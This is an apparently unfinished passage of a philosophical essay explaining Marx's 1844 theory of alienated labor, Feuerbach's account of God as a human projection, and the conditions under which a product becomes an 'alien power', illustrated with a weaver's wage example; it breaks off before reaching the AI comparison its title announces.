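# Marx's 1844 account of the product of labor as an alien power, and whether it describes AI

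## The 1844 manuscripts and their vocabulary

The *Economic and Philosophical Manuscripts of 1844* are three unfinished notebooks that Karl Marx wrote in Paris in the spring and summer of that year, more than two decades before he published *Capital*. They contain his theory of alienated labor, whose central claim is that under wage labor, what a worker makes confronts the worker as an independent and hostile power. Whether this also describes people who build artificial intelligence systems depends on what Marx meant by an alien product. He explained the idea in technical German terms, many of them Hegel's, in a text he never prepared for print.

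### The notebooks

Marx was twenty-five and not yet an economist when he arrived in Paris in October 1843. He had a doctorate in ancient philosophy and had hoped for a university post. Barbour (2022), in *Moments of Motion*, traces the end of that hope to 1842, when the Prussian authorities revoked the teaching license of Marx's mentor, the theologian Bruno Bauer. Marx turned to journalism, but the authorities closed his newspaper in March 1843, and he left for Paris to found a journal with the editor Arnold Ruge. Its only volume included an essay on political economy by Friedrich Engels, which Musto (2009), in *Marx in Paris*, counts among the decisive influences that led Marx to study the economists.

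Marx took notes as he read the economists. Nine notebooks of excerpts survive, more than 200 pages, with the British authors in French translation. Musto reconstructs the dates and finds that Marx alternated between this reading and writing the manuscripts, whereas commentators had long assumed that he finished the reading first. On this chronology, Marx wrote the first manuscript, which contains the argument about alienated labor, in late May and June 1844, and took his notes on David Ricardo only in September. The first manuscript does quote Ricardo, but according to the editors' notes in Progress Publishers' *Marx's Economic & Philosophical Manuscripts of 1844*, Marx copied the whole paragraph containing the quotation from a book by the French writer Eugène Buret. The economics he criticizes in the first manuscript is therefore largely Adam Smith's, and he had only recently begun to study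 it.

The first manuscript has 27 pages, most of which Marx ruled into columns headed wages, profit and rent. On page XXII he began writing straight across the columns and continued this way for six pages. Later editors titled these pages "Estranged Labour". After describing alienation from the worker's side, Marx turns to the non-worker who owns the product, makes three brief points and proposes to look at them more closely, but the text breaks off there. He had also just set himself two problems: what private property is in general, and how human beings come to alienate their labor. He starts on the first, but says of the second only that his way of putting the question already goes far toward answering it.

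Only the last four pages of the second manuscript survive, numbered XL to XLIII, so about 39 pages are missing. Parts of the third manuscript are additions to those missing pages.

Marx planned to publish a book on economics and signed a contract for one on February 1, 1845, the day the French authorities forced him out of Paris. The publisher cancelled the contract the following year, afraid to publish such a revolutionary author. The manuscripts stayed among his papers. Parts appeared in Russian in 1927, and two German editions followed in 1932. One of them, as Musto recounts in *The Myth of the 'Young Marx'*, omitted the first manuscript, and with it the whole argument about alienated labor. The Marx-Engels Institute in Moscow produced the complete one. Its editors supplied the title and many of the headings, and they moved a preface from the third manuscript to the front.

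Barbour objects that this made a bundle of drafts look like a book, and cites the historian Jürgen Rojahn's doubt that the manuscripts are "a work at all". The objection is fair, but it applies less to "Estranged Labour" than to the rest, because Marx wrote that text on consecutive pages and no editor had to assemble it. When Marx leaves an obvious question unanswered, readers can't tell with much confidence whether he had no answer or wrote one on a sheet that is now lost. They also can't simply fill the gaps from *Capital*, because scholars have disputed since 1932 whether the early and the late Marx held the same theory.

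### What the economists leave unexplained

Marx opens "Estranged Labour," in the *Economic and Philosophical Manuscripts of 1844*, by saying of political economy, as economics was then called, "We have accepted its language and its laws." He adopts its concepts of private property, the separation of labor from capital and land, the division of labor, competition, and exchange value. By private property he means here the ownership of the means and products of labor by people who do not do the labor, not the ownership of personal belongings such as a shirt or a toothbrush.

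In the earlier pages of the manuscript, Marx argues from these premises without adding a socialist one. Smith held that the ordinary wage tends toward the lowest that will keep a worker alive and able to raise children. Marx accepts this and considers how workers fare when a society's wealth is shrinking, growing, or at its peak. When wealth is shrinking, workers suffer first and most. When it is growing, employers compete for labor and wages rise, which is the best case for workers. But growth also means that capital accumulates, and capital is stored-up labor, so more and more of what workers have made confronts them as somebody else's property. Meanwhile, they overwork, machines compete with them, and large capitalists ruin small ones, who then join the labor market. When wealth has reached its peak, by Smith's own account, competition for jobs drives wages back to subsistence.

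Marx objects that the economists take private property as a premise and never explain why it exists. To explain what fixes the relation of wages to profit, they appeal to the interest of the capitalists, which is part of what needed explaining. They invoke competition everywhere but attribute it to outside circumstances. In his notes on the French economist Jean-Baptiste Say, which Musto quotes, Marx wrote that the whole discipline rests on "a fact devoid of necessity". He also rejects the usual remedy of telling a story about some original condition of humanity. He compares such a story to the theologian's explanation of evil by the Fall, which assumes as a historical event the very thing in question.

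Marx begins from what he calls an actual economic fact of the present, that workers become poorer the more wealth they produce. He then asks what must be true of their relation to their product for this to happen.

Marx overstates when he describes his results in the draft preface as the outcome of a "wholly empirical analysis". The first manuscript consists in large part of passages from books, and the "fact" he starts from is a conclusion drawn from the economists' theory of wages. A defender of Smith therefore cannot reject Marx's starting point without rejecting Smith, but if Smith was wrong about the level wages tend toward, Marx is wrong too. His other question, why the product should belong to someone other than its maker, does not depend on the level of wages.

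### Objectification, Entäußerung, Entfremdung

Three German nouns carry the argument. *Vergegenständlichung*, objectification, is the neutral one. A joiner spends a week on a table, and at the end of it the week's work exists as a table, outside the joiner, where other people can use it. Labor has taken the form of a lasting object. For Marx this belongs to production of every kind and in every society, and it is no misfortune: through it people reshape the natural world to suit their needs and can see their own abilities in what they have made. (A different use of the word, common in feminist and Kantian ethics, refers to treating a person as a thing. It plays no part here.)

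*Entäußerung* literally means putting something outside oneself, and so giving it up or renouncing it. Hegel used it for the transfer of property, and English law uses "alienate" in the same sense, so a landowner who sells a field alienates it. *Entfremdung* contains the word *fremd*, strange or foreign, and means estrangement. The standard English translation renders *Entäußerung* as "alienation", following Marx's own later usage, and *Entfremdung* as "estrangement". Some scholars want to keep the two well apart. Sørensen, in *Alienation. Recuperating the Classical Discussion of Marx et al*, treats them as overlapping but different, with the worker's renunciation of the product coming first and estrangement building on it. The editors at Progress Publishers think both express a single notion in the manuscripts, and since Marx often sets them side by side as if they were interchangeable,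 the two English words can safely serve as synonyms.

Marx took both terms from Hegel's *The Phenomenology of Mind* (1807). Its subject is spirit (*Geist*), roughly the mind of a human community as it exists in shared thought, customs and institutions. In Hegel's account, spirit cannot remain purely inward. Self-consciousness enters the real world by relinquishing itself, and the world that results then stands opposed to it. An individual's education follows the same course. People start with a merely natural existence, and they acquire what Hegel calls objective validity and actuality only by becoming estranged from that existence through the long discipline of culture. Alienation in this sense is painful but also productive, because nobody becomes a definite kind of person without it.

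Later in the manuscripts, Marx credits Hegel with understanding that human beings make themselves through their labor, but complains that Hegel "sees only the positive, not the negative side of labour." Lukács (1938) puts this passage at the center of his own interpretation in *The Young Hegel*. In *Marx Myths and Legends*, Arthur calls it completely false that Marx took his theory from Hegel's pages on the master and the servant, though many books say he did.

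Marx disagrees with Hegel about whether objectification and alienation are the same thing. If putting one's powers into an outside object already means losing them, then alienation will last as long as people make things, and the most anyone can do is become reconciled to it. Marx denies that the two are the same, writing that objectification appears as loss of the object and bondage to it only "under these economic conditions". Even Lukács equated them in an influential book of 1923, and he acknowledged this in a preface of 1967, as Musto relates in *Alienation Redux*.

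In one sentence of "Estranged Labour", Marx writes of "the estrangement inherent in the nature of labor", which sounds like the view he was attacking. *C. J. Arthur on Marx and Hegel* resolves most of this apparent contradiction by noting that in the manuscripts Marx often uses "labor" as shorthand for wage labor, or for labor that is already estranged.

### Alienation in general

Outside Hegel and Marx, "alienation" has had many uses, from distance from God to insanity. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alienation*, the philosopher David Leopold defines it broadly enough to compare these uses, as a problematic separation of a subject and an object that belong together. The subject may be a person or a group, and the object may be a thing, an institution, another person, or the subject's own self.

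The definition requires a separation, which excludes a woman who has no life outside her family. She may be badly off, but her trouble is too little separation. The separation also has to be problematic. Two boxers who feel hostile toward each other before a fight are not alienated, since nothing about being boxers requires them to be close. The same hostility between a woman and a partner she used to trust is alienation, because it breaks a bond that ought to hold. Anyone who diagnoses alienation therefore has to explain which things belong together and why. Most theorists, including Marx, have based that explanation on human nature.

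Marx's concept is narrower and harsher than Leopold's definition. Wood (1998), in *Alienation*, finds in both Hegel and Marx an activity in which agents place their own essence outside themselves, where it becomes hostile and dominates them. Mere distance or indifference would satisfy Leopold's definition but not Marx's description of the worker's product.

Leopold also distinguishes subjective from objective alienation. People are subjectively alienated when they feel estranged from their work or their society, or find their lives meaningless. They are objectively alienated when their situation, for instance, prevents them from developing and using essential human capacities, whether or not they notice or mind. Either can occur without the other. Hegel believed that modern people felt homeless in a society that was actually a home for them, and so needed to change their attitude more than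 their institutions. Herbert Marcuse, writing about the affluent 1960s, thought the reverse, that people were content in a condition that stunted them. Marx generally expected the two kinds of alienation to occur together. He allowed an exception in *The Holy Family*, written with Engels a few months after the manuscripts, where the capitalists are as estranged as the workers but feel at ease in their estrangement.

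Fetishism is one form of alienation. In Leopold's account, it occurs when something people have created escapes their control, seems independent, and comes to rule them. The model case is religion, based on Ludwig Feuerbach's theory that God is a human creation. Marx later described capital in the same way. Other kinds of alienation lack these features. Modern people may be estranged from nature, but they did not make it, and it would be odd to say that nature tyrannizes over them when they plunder it.

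The word "appearance" can mislead here by suggesting that the creation's rule over its makers is a mistake that clear thinking would dispel. The Russian economist Isaak Rubin insisted in 1928 that in a market economy fetishism is a feature of social reality as well as of people's beliefs about it. Marx's 1844 phrase "alien power" fits Rubin's reading better than "appearance" does. Marx means something people have made that is independent of them and dominates them, and the domination he describes can deprive a worker of food and employment.

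### The four dimensions of alienated labor

In "Estranged Labour" Marx distinguishes four things from which wage labor separates the worker:

1. **The product.** Workers neither own nor control what they make, and it confronts them as a power over them.
2. **The activity of work.** They work under compulsion and for someone else, so that the work itself feels like no part of their own lives.
3. **Species-being** (*Gattungswesen*). Wage labor reduces to a means of survival what Marx, with a term from Feuerbach, takes to be distinctive of humans, that they act consciously and freely and can take any kind of thing, including their own kind, as an object.
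4. **Other people.** Each person comes to regard others from the position that he himself occupies as a worker.

Marx says that he deduces the third of these four forms of estrangement from the first two, and he calls the fourth an immediate consequence of the others. Scholars still discuss how tight these deductions are. Bárzana (2026) argues in *The Shape of Estrangement in Marx's 1844 Economic and Philosophical Manuscripts* that Marx reaches one form by asking what must hold for another to be possible, and compares the resulting structure to a spiral.

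The rest of Marx's account depends on his claim about human nature. Jonathan Wolff and Leopold, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Marx* (2003), imagine a theorist who thinks that humans are by nature solitary and selfish. This theorist could agree with Marx that work under capitalism makes people isolated and selfish, but deny that it alienates them, because it would bring them closer to their nature. Wolff and Leopold add that alienated labor in Marx's sense could in principle be well paid, secure and limited in hours. Marx starts from the fact of poverty, but it is not part of what he means by alienation.

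## Feuerbach on God as a human creation that rules its creators

Marx took from the philosopher Ludwig Feuerbach both the term species-being and the idea of a human creation that comes to rule its creators. In *Essence of Christianity* (1841), Feuerbach described God as such a creation. He argued that people attribute the best human qualities to a separate being, then worship and obey that being without recognizing the qualities as their own. In English this idea is usually called projection. Stewart (2021), in *Feuerbach's Conception of Theology or Philosophy of Religion as Anthropology*, points out that Feuerbach's verb, *vergegenständlichen*, literally means to objectify. Marx's neutral noun for putting labor into a lasting thing, *Vergegenständlichung*, comes from the same verb.

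According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ludwig Andreas Feuerbach*, Feuerbach attended all of Hegel's Berlin lectures within two years, except those on aesthetics. He later ruined his chances of a university post by publishing satirical verses against the Pietists, a devout Protestant movement, and worked instead in a remote village, where his wife had inherited part of a porcelain factory. Engels remembered Feuerbach's *The Essence of Christianity* as a liberation for himself and Marx. In 1844 Marx wrote to Feuerbach that two of Feuerbach's more recent works had given socialism a philosophical foundation, though Feuerbach was only then beginning to read socialist authors.

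### From human attributes to a human God

Feuerbach starts from the observation that animals have no religion. He concludes that religion depends on an ability animals lack, that of thinking about one's own kind. A person knows what it is to be human as well as what it is to be this particular individual. For Feuerbach, being human means thinking, willing and loving, and each individual does these things within limits. People mind their limits, he holds, only because they know that others of their kind don't share them. A coward reproaches himself because he knows that other people are brave. Everyone therefore has some idea of human powers free of his or her own shortcomings.

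In the second section of the introduction, Feuerbach argues from this idea to the nature of God. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The attributes that believers give to God are human attributes without the limits of individual people.
2. A subject is nothing apart from its attributes.
3. Therefore the divine subject is human too.

He supports the first premise with examples from several religions. Zeus is the strongest of the gods because Homer's Greeks thought physical strength glorious, and the ancient Germans' highest god was a god of war because they admired warriors above all. The Christian God is a father and a lawgiver, just and merciful, and people can be all of these things to one another. Feuerbach adds that if birds had a god, it would have wings. He also quotes the philosopher Leibniz, a believer, who wrote that God's perfections are those of our own souls, but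 that God has them without limit.

Many believers of his day could have accepted this much and still said that a real God exists behind the human words. Feuerbach answers them with his second premise, "The predicate is the truth of the subject," by which he means that a thing's nature consists in its qualities. A thing without qualities would have no effect on anyone, and nobody could even think about it. A God without wisdom, love or power would be indistinguishable from no God at all. Anyone who admits that God's attributes are a human picture must therefore admit the same of the being they describe. Feuerbach regards the doctrine of an unknowable God as a sly form of atheism, convenient for people who want to forget about God without denying him.

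Feuerbach considers the objection that God has infinitely many attributes, of which people know only the few that resemble their own. He answers that only the human species has such endless variety, since each new person adds a new talent to it.

A subtler reply comes from Immanuel Kant. *Feuerbach's Anthropomorphic Critique of Kant's Theism* (Matz 2025) identifies him as one of the book's main targets. Kant thought that people have to conceive of God as an intelligent cause of the world, but that this describes God only in relation to the world they experience, not as he is in himself. Feuerbach answers that people can distinguish how a thing appears to them from how it is only if it could appear to them differently. Human beings can't conceive of a highest being in any but human terms, so for them the distinction is empty. Feuerbach thinks it would be ludicrous for a bird to say that God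 appears to it as a bird, but that it doesn't know what God is in himself.

The bird is a bad example for Feuerbach. We can see that having wings is not the highest state, so a bird that doubted it was would be right. If the bird's idea of God shows only the limits of birds, ours may show only the limits of human beings, and Kant's distinction survives.

Feuerbach thinks that wisdom, love and justice are real and would be just as valuable if no God possessed them. He thinks the true atheist is the person to whom they mean nothing. Early in 1842 he still wanted his position to be called "anthropotheism" rather than atheism, because he meant to affirm that humanity itself is divine.

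### How believers become objects for God

In Feuerbach's account, believers first admire their own qualities as if they were God's. A further step, which he calls the secret of religion, turns this mistake into a form of rule. People objectify their own nature, turn the result into a person with a mind and will, and then see themselves as the object of that person's attention. They now believe that God watches them, judges them, and cares whether they are good.

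Suppose a woman wants to become more honest. On Feuerbach's account, the wish comes from her own knowledge of what a good human being is like. But she has placed goodness in God, so she experiences the wish as God's command and thanks God if she succeeds. Feuerbach writes that such conceptions "animate, determine, and govern" the people who hold them.

Feuerbach thinks believers do not choose to objectify human nature as God. He considers religious objectification as necessary as art and language, and contrasts it with the arbitrary abstractions of philosophers. Believers also don't know that they are doing it, and he considers this ignorance essential to religion. They do see it in other religions. Each new religion condemns the earlier ones as idolatry, the worship of something merely human, and makes an exception for itself.

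### What believers give up and get back

"In order to enrich God, man must become poor," Feuerbach writes. The makers become poorer or weaker as the thing they have made becomes richer or stronger, and Marx would claim the same of wage labor. Feuerbach explains that the more human God becomes, the more strongly theologians have to insist on the difference between God and humanity. In his view, everything positive in the idea of God comes from human nature, so they can preserve the difference only by taking a low view of human beings. In his notes he cites a church council which taught that, however similar people imagine the creator and the creature to be, they must imagine the dissimilarity as greater. He also quotes the medieval theologian Anselm, who wrote that God honors those who despise themselves.

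Feuerbach's main example is monks. Their vow of chastity obliged them to repress sexual love, but they were free to love the image of woman they had in the Virgin Mary. The more they loved her, the more easily they did without real women. As they attached more importance to destroying desire, Mary became more important to them, until she was more prominent in their minds than Christ or God. Nuns similarly had a heavenly bridegroom. Feuerbach argues that whenever believers deny something in themselves, they attribute it to God. They distrust their own reason but worship a God who makes plans and, like a teacher, adapts his lessons to his pupils. They also believe that they are incapable of good and that God is perfectly good.

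The monks are weak evidence for an inverse relation, because Feuerbach doesn't compare them with married Catholics, many of whom were also devoted to Mary.

Feuerbach also adds a qualification that summaries of his theory often omit. The Encyclopedia of Religion and Society's *Feuerbach, Ludwig*, for example, quotes the sentence about enriching God but leaves out what follows. Feuerbach goes on to say that what people take from themselves is "preserved in God", where they enjoy it in a richer form. A monk who has given up women can still love the Virgin Mary. A believer who thinks herself worthless also believes that God's whole concern is her salvation, and Feuerbach sees the highest exaltation behind this apparent humiliation. He compares the process to the circulation of the blood, which flows out through the arteries and back through the veins. In his account, believers cast out their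 own nature and then take it back into their hearts as the work of God within them.

If believers get back everything they give to God, it is not obvious what they have lost. The woman who thanks God for her honesty is honest, but she doesn't know that the honesty is her own. In *Feuerbach's Religious Illusion*, Gerrish (1997) describes the harm as people placing their own possibilities outside themselves and then seeing themselves as unworthy by comparison.

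Feuerbach thought that, over the course of history, people were gradually coming to recognize as human what they had attributed to God, a process he called reappropriation. In his disparaging account of Judaism, the ancient Israelites took even the urge to keep clean for a divine command, whereas Christians left such matters to human judgment and credited God only with their good impulses. He expected the process to continue, and wrote that "what is regarded as atheism today will be religion tomorrow."

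### Does the human origin of the idea disprove God?

The best-known objection to Feuerbach is that something we wish for may still exist. bethinking's *God as Wish Fulfilment?* quotes the philosopher Eduard von Hartmann, who made this point while agreeing that nothing exists merely because we wish for it. The article adds that atheism could be a wish too. Gerrish likewise thinks that self-serving motives may make a belief look suspicious but are not evidence about whether its object is real. He also doubts that the motives are always self-serving, since some religions require people to accept a world that is not as they would like it, or make moral demands that go against their desires. Feuerbach interpreted self-denial as a subtle kind of self-love, but Gerrish finds that hard to believe of someone like Mother Teresa.

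Hartmann thought that Feuerbach's whole case rested on the fallacy about wishes. This is unfair to the introduction of 1841, where the argument depends on God's attributes. But that argument has a similar gap. Galileo's idea of mountains on the moon came from mountains on Earth, and the moon does have mountains. Where people got an idea doesn't settle whether anything corresponds to it. (Nor does the fact that people read human qualities into an AI system show that the system lacks them.)

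Feuerbach's conclusion doesn't follow even if both premises are true. A subject may be nothing without its attributes, but two different subjects can have the same kind of attributes. A wise God and a wise woman could both exist. To rule out the God, Feuerbach would need the stronger premise that only human beings have wisdom, love and justice, which believers deny. Believers also explain the resemblance by saying that God made human beings in his image, and his argument doesn't rule this out.

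Feuerbach can still argue from economy that if human nature accounts for everything in the idea of God, there is no need to suppose that God exists as well. The strength of this argument depends on a person's other reasons for believing. Matz defends it against Kant, where it is strongest. Kant held that reason needs the idea of God, both to understand nature as an ordered whole and to hope that happiness will one day be proportionate to virtue. Matz replies that these needs may reflect only what people are like, not how the universe is, which is a serious objection when the need is itself the reason for believing.

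Feuerbach's argument has less force against someone whose belief rests on revelation. The Protestant theologian Karl Barth, for example, agreed that religion is a human product but said that Christian theology is about the word of God instead. Gerrish observes that, from Feuerbach's point of view, Barth was simply giving Christianity a privilege again.

Stewart raises a different objection, to Feuerbach's claim that theology is really anthropology, the study of human beings. A concept of God with human elements is still a concept of God, just as the study of people is not particle physics even though people consist of atoms. Matz thinks the comparison fails because Feuerbach is defending a version of Christianity without the supernatural, in which human love is itself divine. Feuerbach did protest in his 1843 preface that he had never said God is nothing. But he can hardly claim to be rescuing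 Christianity, since, as Stewart says, a pious Christian would not pray to a projection.

Marx's theory of labor doesn't depend on Feuerbach's disputed claim that human beings made God, because it is about products such as cloth, which everyone agrees people make.

### Must praise of God lower people?

The inverse relation could be false even if God is a human creation. Admiring a friend's courage doesn't make a person less brave, and it may make some people braver. In the passage from Leibniz that Feuerbach quotes, people have some knowledge and goodness, and God has all of it. On that view, someone can praise God's goodness without denying that people are good.

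Eugen Schoenfeld tested the claim empirically in *Images of God and Man* (1987). He took Feuerbach to mean that people who give God human attributes will see human beings as God's opposite, and he compared the qualities that people attribute to each. People mostly attributed similar qualities to both, though they saw man as egocentric, unlike God, and as not quite so powerful. The result did not depend on how widespread or important the attributes were. Schoenfeld concluded that his findings "overwhelmingly refute" the claim that God is a source of self-alienation. In his later entry for the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society, he wrote only that giving God a positive quality doesn't automatically lead people to give human beings a negative one.

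The later wording is better. Feuerbach said that people *must* become poor for God to become rich, and a group of people who think well of both is enough to refute that. But belief in God may still make some people poor in this sense. Feuerbach was thinking of monks and of theologians such as Augustine and Anselm, who had a much darker view of human nature than most people probably had in the 1980s. People may also think differently of themselves than of humanity in general, and Anselm advised people to despise themselves. The difference in power seems to support Feuerbach better, since he was describing a creation that rules its creators. But anyone who believes in an almighty God will consider people less powerful, whether or not the belief has made them poorer.

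Feuerbach could also appeal to his own qualification and reply that people who think well of humanity have perhaps already taken back what they once gave to God. But if self-despising believers are evidence of the giving and self-respecting believers are evidence of the taking back, no survey could count against him. He would have to say beforehand which believers should show which, and in the introduction he doesn't. The inverse relation is therefore best understood as a feature of some kinds of religious life, especially ascetic ones, rather than a law of religion.

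### Marx's fourth thesis

Marx wrote the eleven short notes known as *Theses On Feuerbach* in the spring of 1845, and Engels published them, slightly edited, in 1888. In the fourth note, Marx grants that Feuerbach has traced the religious world back to its basis in the secular one, but objects that he doesn't explain why people in the secular world set up a second world in the clouds. Marx thinks only conflicts and divisions within secular life can explain this, so people have to change the conditions that produce the projection as well as expose it. His example is the holy family of Jesus, Mary and Joseph. He argues that once people discover that the holy family is a projection of the earthly one, they must go on to criticize the earthly family in theory and abolish it in practice.

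Marx gives the reason in two further notes. In the sixth, he denies that each individual has a human essence within them, and says that what people are consists in their social relations. In the seventh, he says that religious feeling is itself a social product, and that the individual Feuerbach analyzes belongs to a particular form of society. In the case of the monks, the objection would be that Feuerbach explains where their love went after they took their vows, but not what kind of society led so many men to enter monasteries.

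Feuerbach is less open to this criticism than Marx suggests, because he does relate religion to history. In his account, the Greek gods have Greek qualities, and people put their gods in temples only once they live in houses themselves. This explains the character of a people's gods, but not why people place their own qualities outside themselves. Marx's criticism holds on that point, because Feuerbach offers little more than a comparison with children, who see human nature in other people before they find it in themselves.

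Marx asserts, without arguing, that the projection "can only be explained" by social divisions, and his only example is the family. Later in the 1840s Feuerbach developed another explanation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects with the needs of finite, embodied beings who want to stay alive and be happy. People depend on natural forces they can't control, and they make these forces less frightening by imagining them as persons. If this is right, religion has a source that would remain in a classless society, because people would still fall ill and die.

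### The comparison with religion in "Estranged Labour"

When Marx wrote "Estranged Labour" in 1844, he had not yet put these objections on paper, and he repeatedly used religion as a model for wage labor. He borrows most closely from Feuerbach when he says that workers become poorer as the world of objects they create becomes more powerful, and that the same thing happens in religion: "The more man puts into God, the less he retains in himself." He leaves out Feuerbach's qualification that what people put into God returns to them, as blood returns to the heart.

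Marx's second comparison is about the activity of work rather than its product. In religion, he says, the activity of a person's own imagination, brain and heart acts on them as if it came from a god or a devil. In the same way, the worker's activity belongs to someone else. In a third comparison, Marx argues that private property was originally the result of alienated labor, though it seems to be the cause, just as the gods were originally the effect of confusion in human minds and not its cause. Later, he adds, private property and alienated labor reinforce each other.

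Marx also brings in the priest, whom Feuerbach's argument doesn't need because a believer alone with the idea of God would be enough. Marx asks who the worker's product belongs to and rejects the gods as an answer. Even when people in Egypt, India and Mexico built temples in the service of the gods, he says, the gods alone were never the masters of labor. He then claims that people can be estranged from themselves only through their relations with other people, so religious estrangement necessarily appears in the relation between the layman and the priest.

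In the third of his *Economic and Philosophic Manuscripts of 1844*, Marx writes that religious estrangement takes place only in consciousness, while economic estrangement is "that of real life". He notes that communism begins with atheism in the case of the British socialist Robert Owen, but that atheism is at first far from being communism. On Feuerbach's account, believers recover God's qualities by seeing that those qualities are human. But a weaver who sees that the cloth is the product of her own work does not recover it, because it still belongs to her employer.

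## The product of labor as an alien power

A weaver whose cloth belongs to her employer has lost something she made, but that alone doesn't give the cloth power over her, any more than selling bread gives the loaves power over a baker. In the opening pages of "Estranged Labour", Marx tries to explain how products come to dominate the people who make them, and he begins with the poverty of workers.

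### From poverty to the alien product

Marx starts from the economic fact that workers become poorer the more wealth they produce. Their poverty therefore can't be due to producing too little, so he looks for the cause in their relation to the product.

The worker's poverty, Marx continues, merely expresses the fact that the product confronts labor "as something alien, as a power independent of the producer". He connects the two through objectification, the process by which labor becomes a thing. A week of weaving becomes a length of cloth, and under wage labor the weaver loses the cloth in the act of making it. Marx doesn't explain here how the lost cloth gains power over the weaver, but the step is easy to supply. The owner sells the cloth and spends part of the money on looms and yarn, which the weaver needs in order to work the next week. Marx concludes that the more objects workers produce,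 the fewer they can possess and the more they fall under the sway of their own product, capital.

The word "merely" hides a large gap in the argument, which Bárzana tries to fill. Employers don't steal the cloth, and no court would convict them of theft. Workers can lose their products systematically and legally only if the products were never theirs. Bárzana then argues that the materials and tools must already have belonged to someone else, because a carpenter who owned the oak and the tools would own the finished table, and it is hard to see how anyone could take it from him.

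This explains how workers lose the product, but not why losing it should make them poor. Peasants who own their land and keep everything they grow will also become poorer if each generation has more people to feed from the same fields. A well-paid engineer owns nothing she designs at work, yet lives comfortably. The terms of employment already make clear that the cloth belongs to the employer. Marx needed poverty to show that the arrangement does harm, because without poverty or some other injury he would have no reason to call the cloth hostile.

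Having inferred from the workers' poverty that their product is alien to them, Marx also argues in the opposite direction, that their poverty and their bondage to the product follow from its being alien. This need not be circular. A doctor can infer an infection from a fever and then explain the fever by the infection. But unlike a careful doctor, who would look for other causes of the fever, Marx doesn't consider what else could keep wages down.

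It is also unclear which product Marx has in mind. The weaver's cloth goes to a shop, and a stranger makes it into shirts. She depends on a loom and a stock of yarn, which other people made. Marx can call these her product only because he is thinking of workers as a class, who together make the things each of them depends on. The claim is usually false for one weaver and one piece of cloth.

### Depending on the product for work and for food

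According to Marx, workers depend on objects in two ways. They need materials and tools to work, so a weaver cannot weave without yarn and a loom. They also need food, clothing and shelter to stay alive. He calls both kinds of object "means of life" and says that nature supplies both.

People in every kind of society have depended on nature in these two ways. Marx thinks that wage labor turns this dependence into servitude, because workers *receive* both kinds of object. An employer has to give them work before they can use their skills, and they have to earn a wage before they can eat. The weaver has to work for wages to stay alive, and she has to stay alive to work for wages. A smallholder with a loom and a potato patch also has to work to eat and eat to work, but he doesn't need anyone to hire him first.

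Marx adds that workers make this worse by working, because the more they appropriate the natural world through their labor, the less of it remains for them to work on or live from. He gives no example, but draining a marsh would fit. Laborers who drain one for its owner may lose the place where they fished and cut reeds, and afterward they can use the new field only as hired hands.

In "Wages of Labour", an earlier part of the first manuscript, Marx describes the power this gives employers in more practical terms. He says the capitalist can live longer without the worker than the worker can without the capitalist. Employers combine easily, while the law forbids workers to do so. (This was true of France in 1844, but Parliament had legalized trade unions in Britain, with restrictions, twenty years earlier.) Workers have no rent or interest to fall back on, and they have to compete for work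 as well as for pay. In a dispute, the side that can wait longer usually gets its way. When Marx calls the product hostile, he means that the more of it workers produce for others, the worse their own position becomes, not that cloth and looms have intentions.

### Five conditions for an alien power

Marx never defines an alien power, but his description of the worker's product contains five conditions:

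1. Human origin. People made the thing. Marx calls the product "labor which has been embodied in an object".
2. Not belonging to the maker. The worker creates it as "a product not belonging to him".
3. Independence of the maker's will. It exists outside the worker, "independently, as something alien to him".
4. Power over the maker. It becomes "a power on its own confronting him".
5. The inverse relation, which Marx took over from Feuerbach's account of God. "Therefore, the greater this product, the less is he himself."

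The word "alien" makes these conditions look more closely connected than they are. The German *fremd* is also the ordinary word for what belongs to someone else, and *fremdes Eigentum* means another person's property. Marx can therefore move from a product that the worker doesn't own, to one that the worker doesn't control, to one that is hostile, without changing the adjective.

In ordinary life, not owning what you made, not controlling it, and being harmed by it often occur separately. An architect employed by a large firm neither owns nor controls the library she designed, but it does her no harm and may get her a better job. A head gardener may control every detail of a garden he planted, although it belongs to the family that employs him. A farmer owns the dam he built, but it can still burst and flood his house. Parents even hope that their children will become independent of their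 will.

An employer's ownership of the cloth thus satisfies the second condition and, in most workplaces, the third. The fourth depends on how badly the worker needs what the employer has. The fifth is harder to assess because Marx states it in several forms. Historians can use records of wages and prices to check his claim that the more workers produce, the less they have to consume. But those records can't settle his claims that workers become more powerless as labor becomes more powerful, and more deformed as their products become better formed.

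### A weaver's wage

Suppose a weaver's output sells for 20 shillings a week, leaving out the cost of materials. Her wage is 10 shillings, and the mill owner keeps the other 10. After an improvement to the mill, her output sells for 40 shillings a week, and the owner raises her wage to 11. The prices of the things she buys stay the same.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Value of weekly output | 20s. | 40s. |
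| Weaver's wage | 10s. | 11s. |
| Weaver's share of output | 50% | 27.5% |
| Owner's part | 10s. | 29s. |

The weaver's wage has risen by 10 percent and buys 10 percent more, so in absolute terms she is less poor. She may still be poor. If her household needs 12 shillings a week, she still can't support it. But it isn't true of her that the more she produces, the less she has to consume.

In relative terms she has become poorer, since her share of what she produces has fallen from 50 to 27.5 percent. Marx knew the distinction. In "Wages of Labour" he copied out a passage in which the German writer Wilhelm Schulz says that relative poverty can increase while absolute poverty diminishes. Schulz's reason is that needs and desires grow along with total production. His example is an Arctic people, the Samoyed, who live on fish oil and rancid fish but are not poor, because they all have the same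 needs. In a country where output per head rises by a third in ten years, he says, a worker whose pay stays the same has become poorer by a third. (The correct figure is a quarter, because the old wage is three quarters of what the worker would need to keep pace.)

A share of output doesn't measure power either. If trade collapsed and the weaver's output sold for only 12 shillings while her wage fell to 9, her share would rise to 75 percent. But she would be poorer than ever and probably closer to losing her job.

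The growth of the owner's part is more relevant to power. At first, what he kept from one weaver would have paid the wage of one more. After the change, it would pay more than two and a half. If he spends the money on new looms and people to work them, his mill will do more of the district's weaving, and it will be harder to make a living anywhere else. Marx has this kind of process in mind when he says that, as wages rise, the product becomes "something ever more alien" to the worker.

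But the same raise can make the weaver less dependent. Suppose she lives alone and needs 9 shillings a week. On 10 shillings a week, she has to work nine weeks to save enough for one week without pay, while on 11 shillings it takes her four and a half. She can then hold out longer in a dispute, though so can the owner. Whether she has gained or lost power on balance depends on facts that aren't in the table, such as whether there is another mill in town.

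The owner could also object that the weaver didn't produce the extra 20 shillings, since she may work no harder than before and he may have paid for the new loom that doubled her output. Marx would answer that other workers built the loom. That defends workers as a class, but it gives this weaver no particular claim to the extra cloth. The example shows how the proceeds are divided but not who deserves them.

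### What happened to British wages

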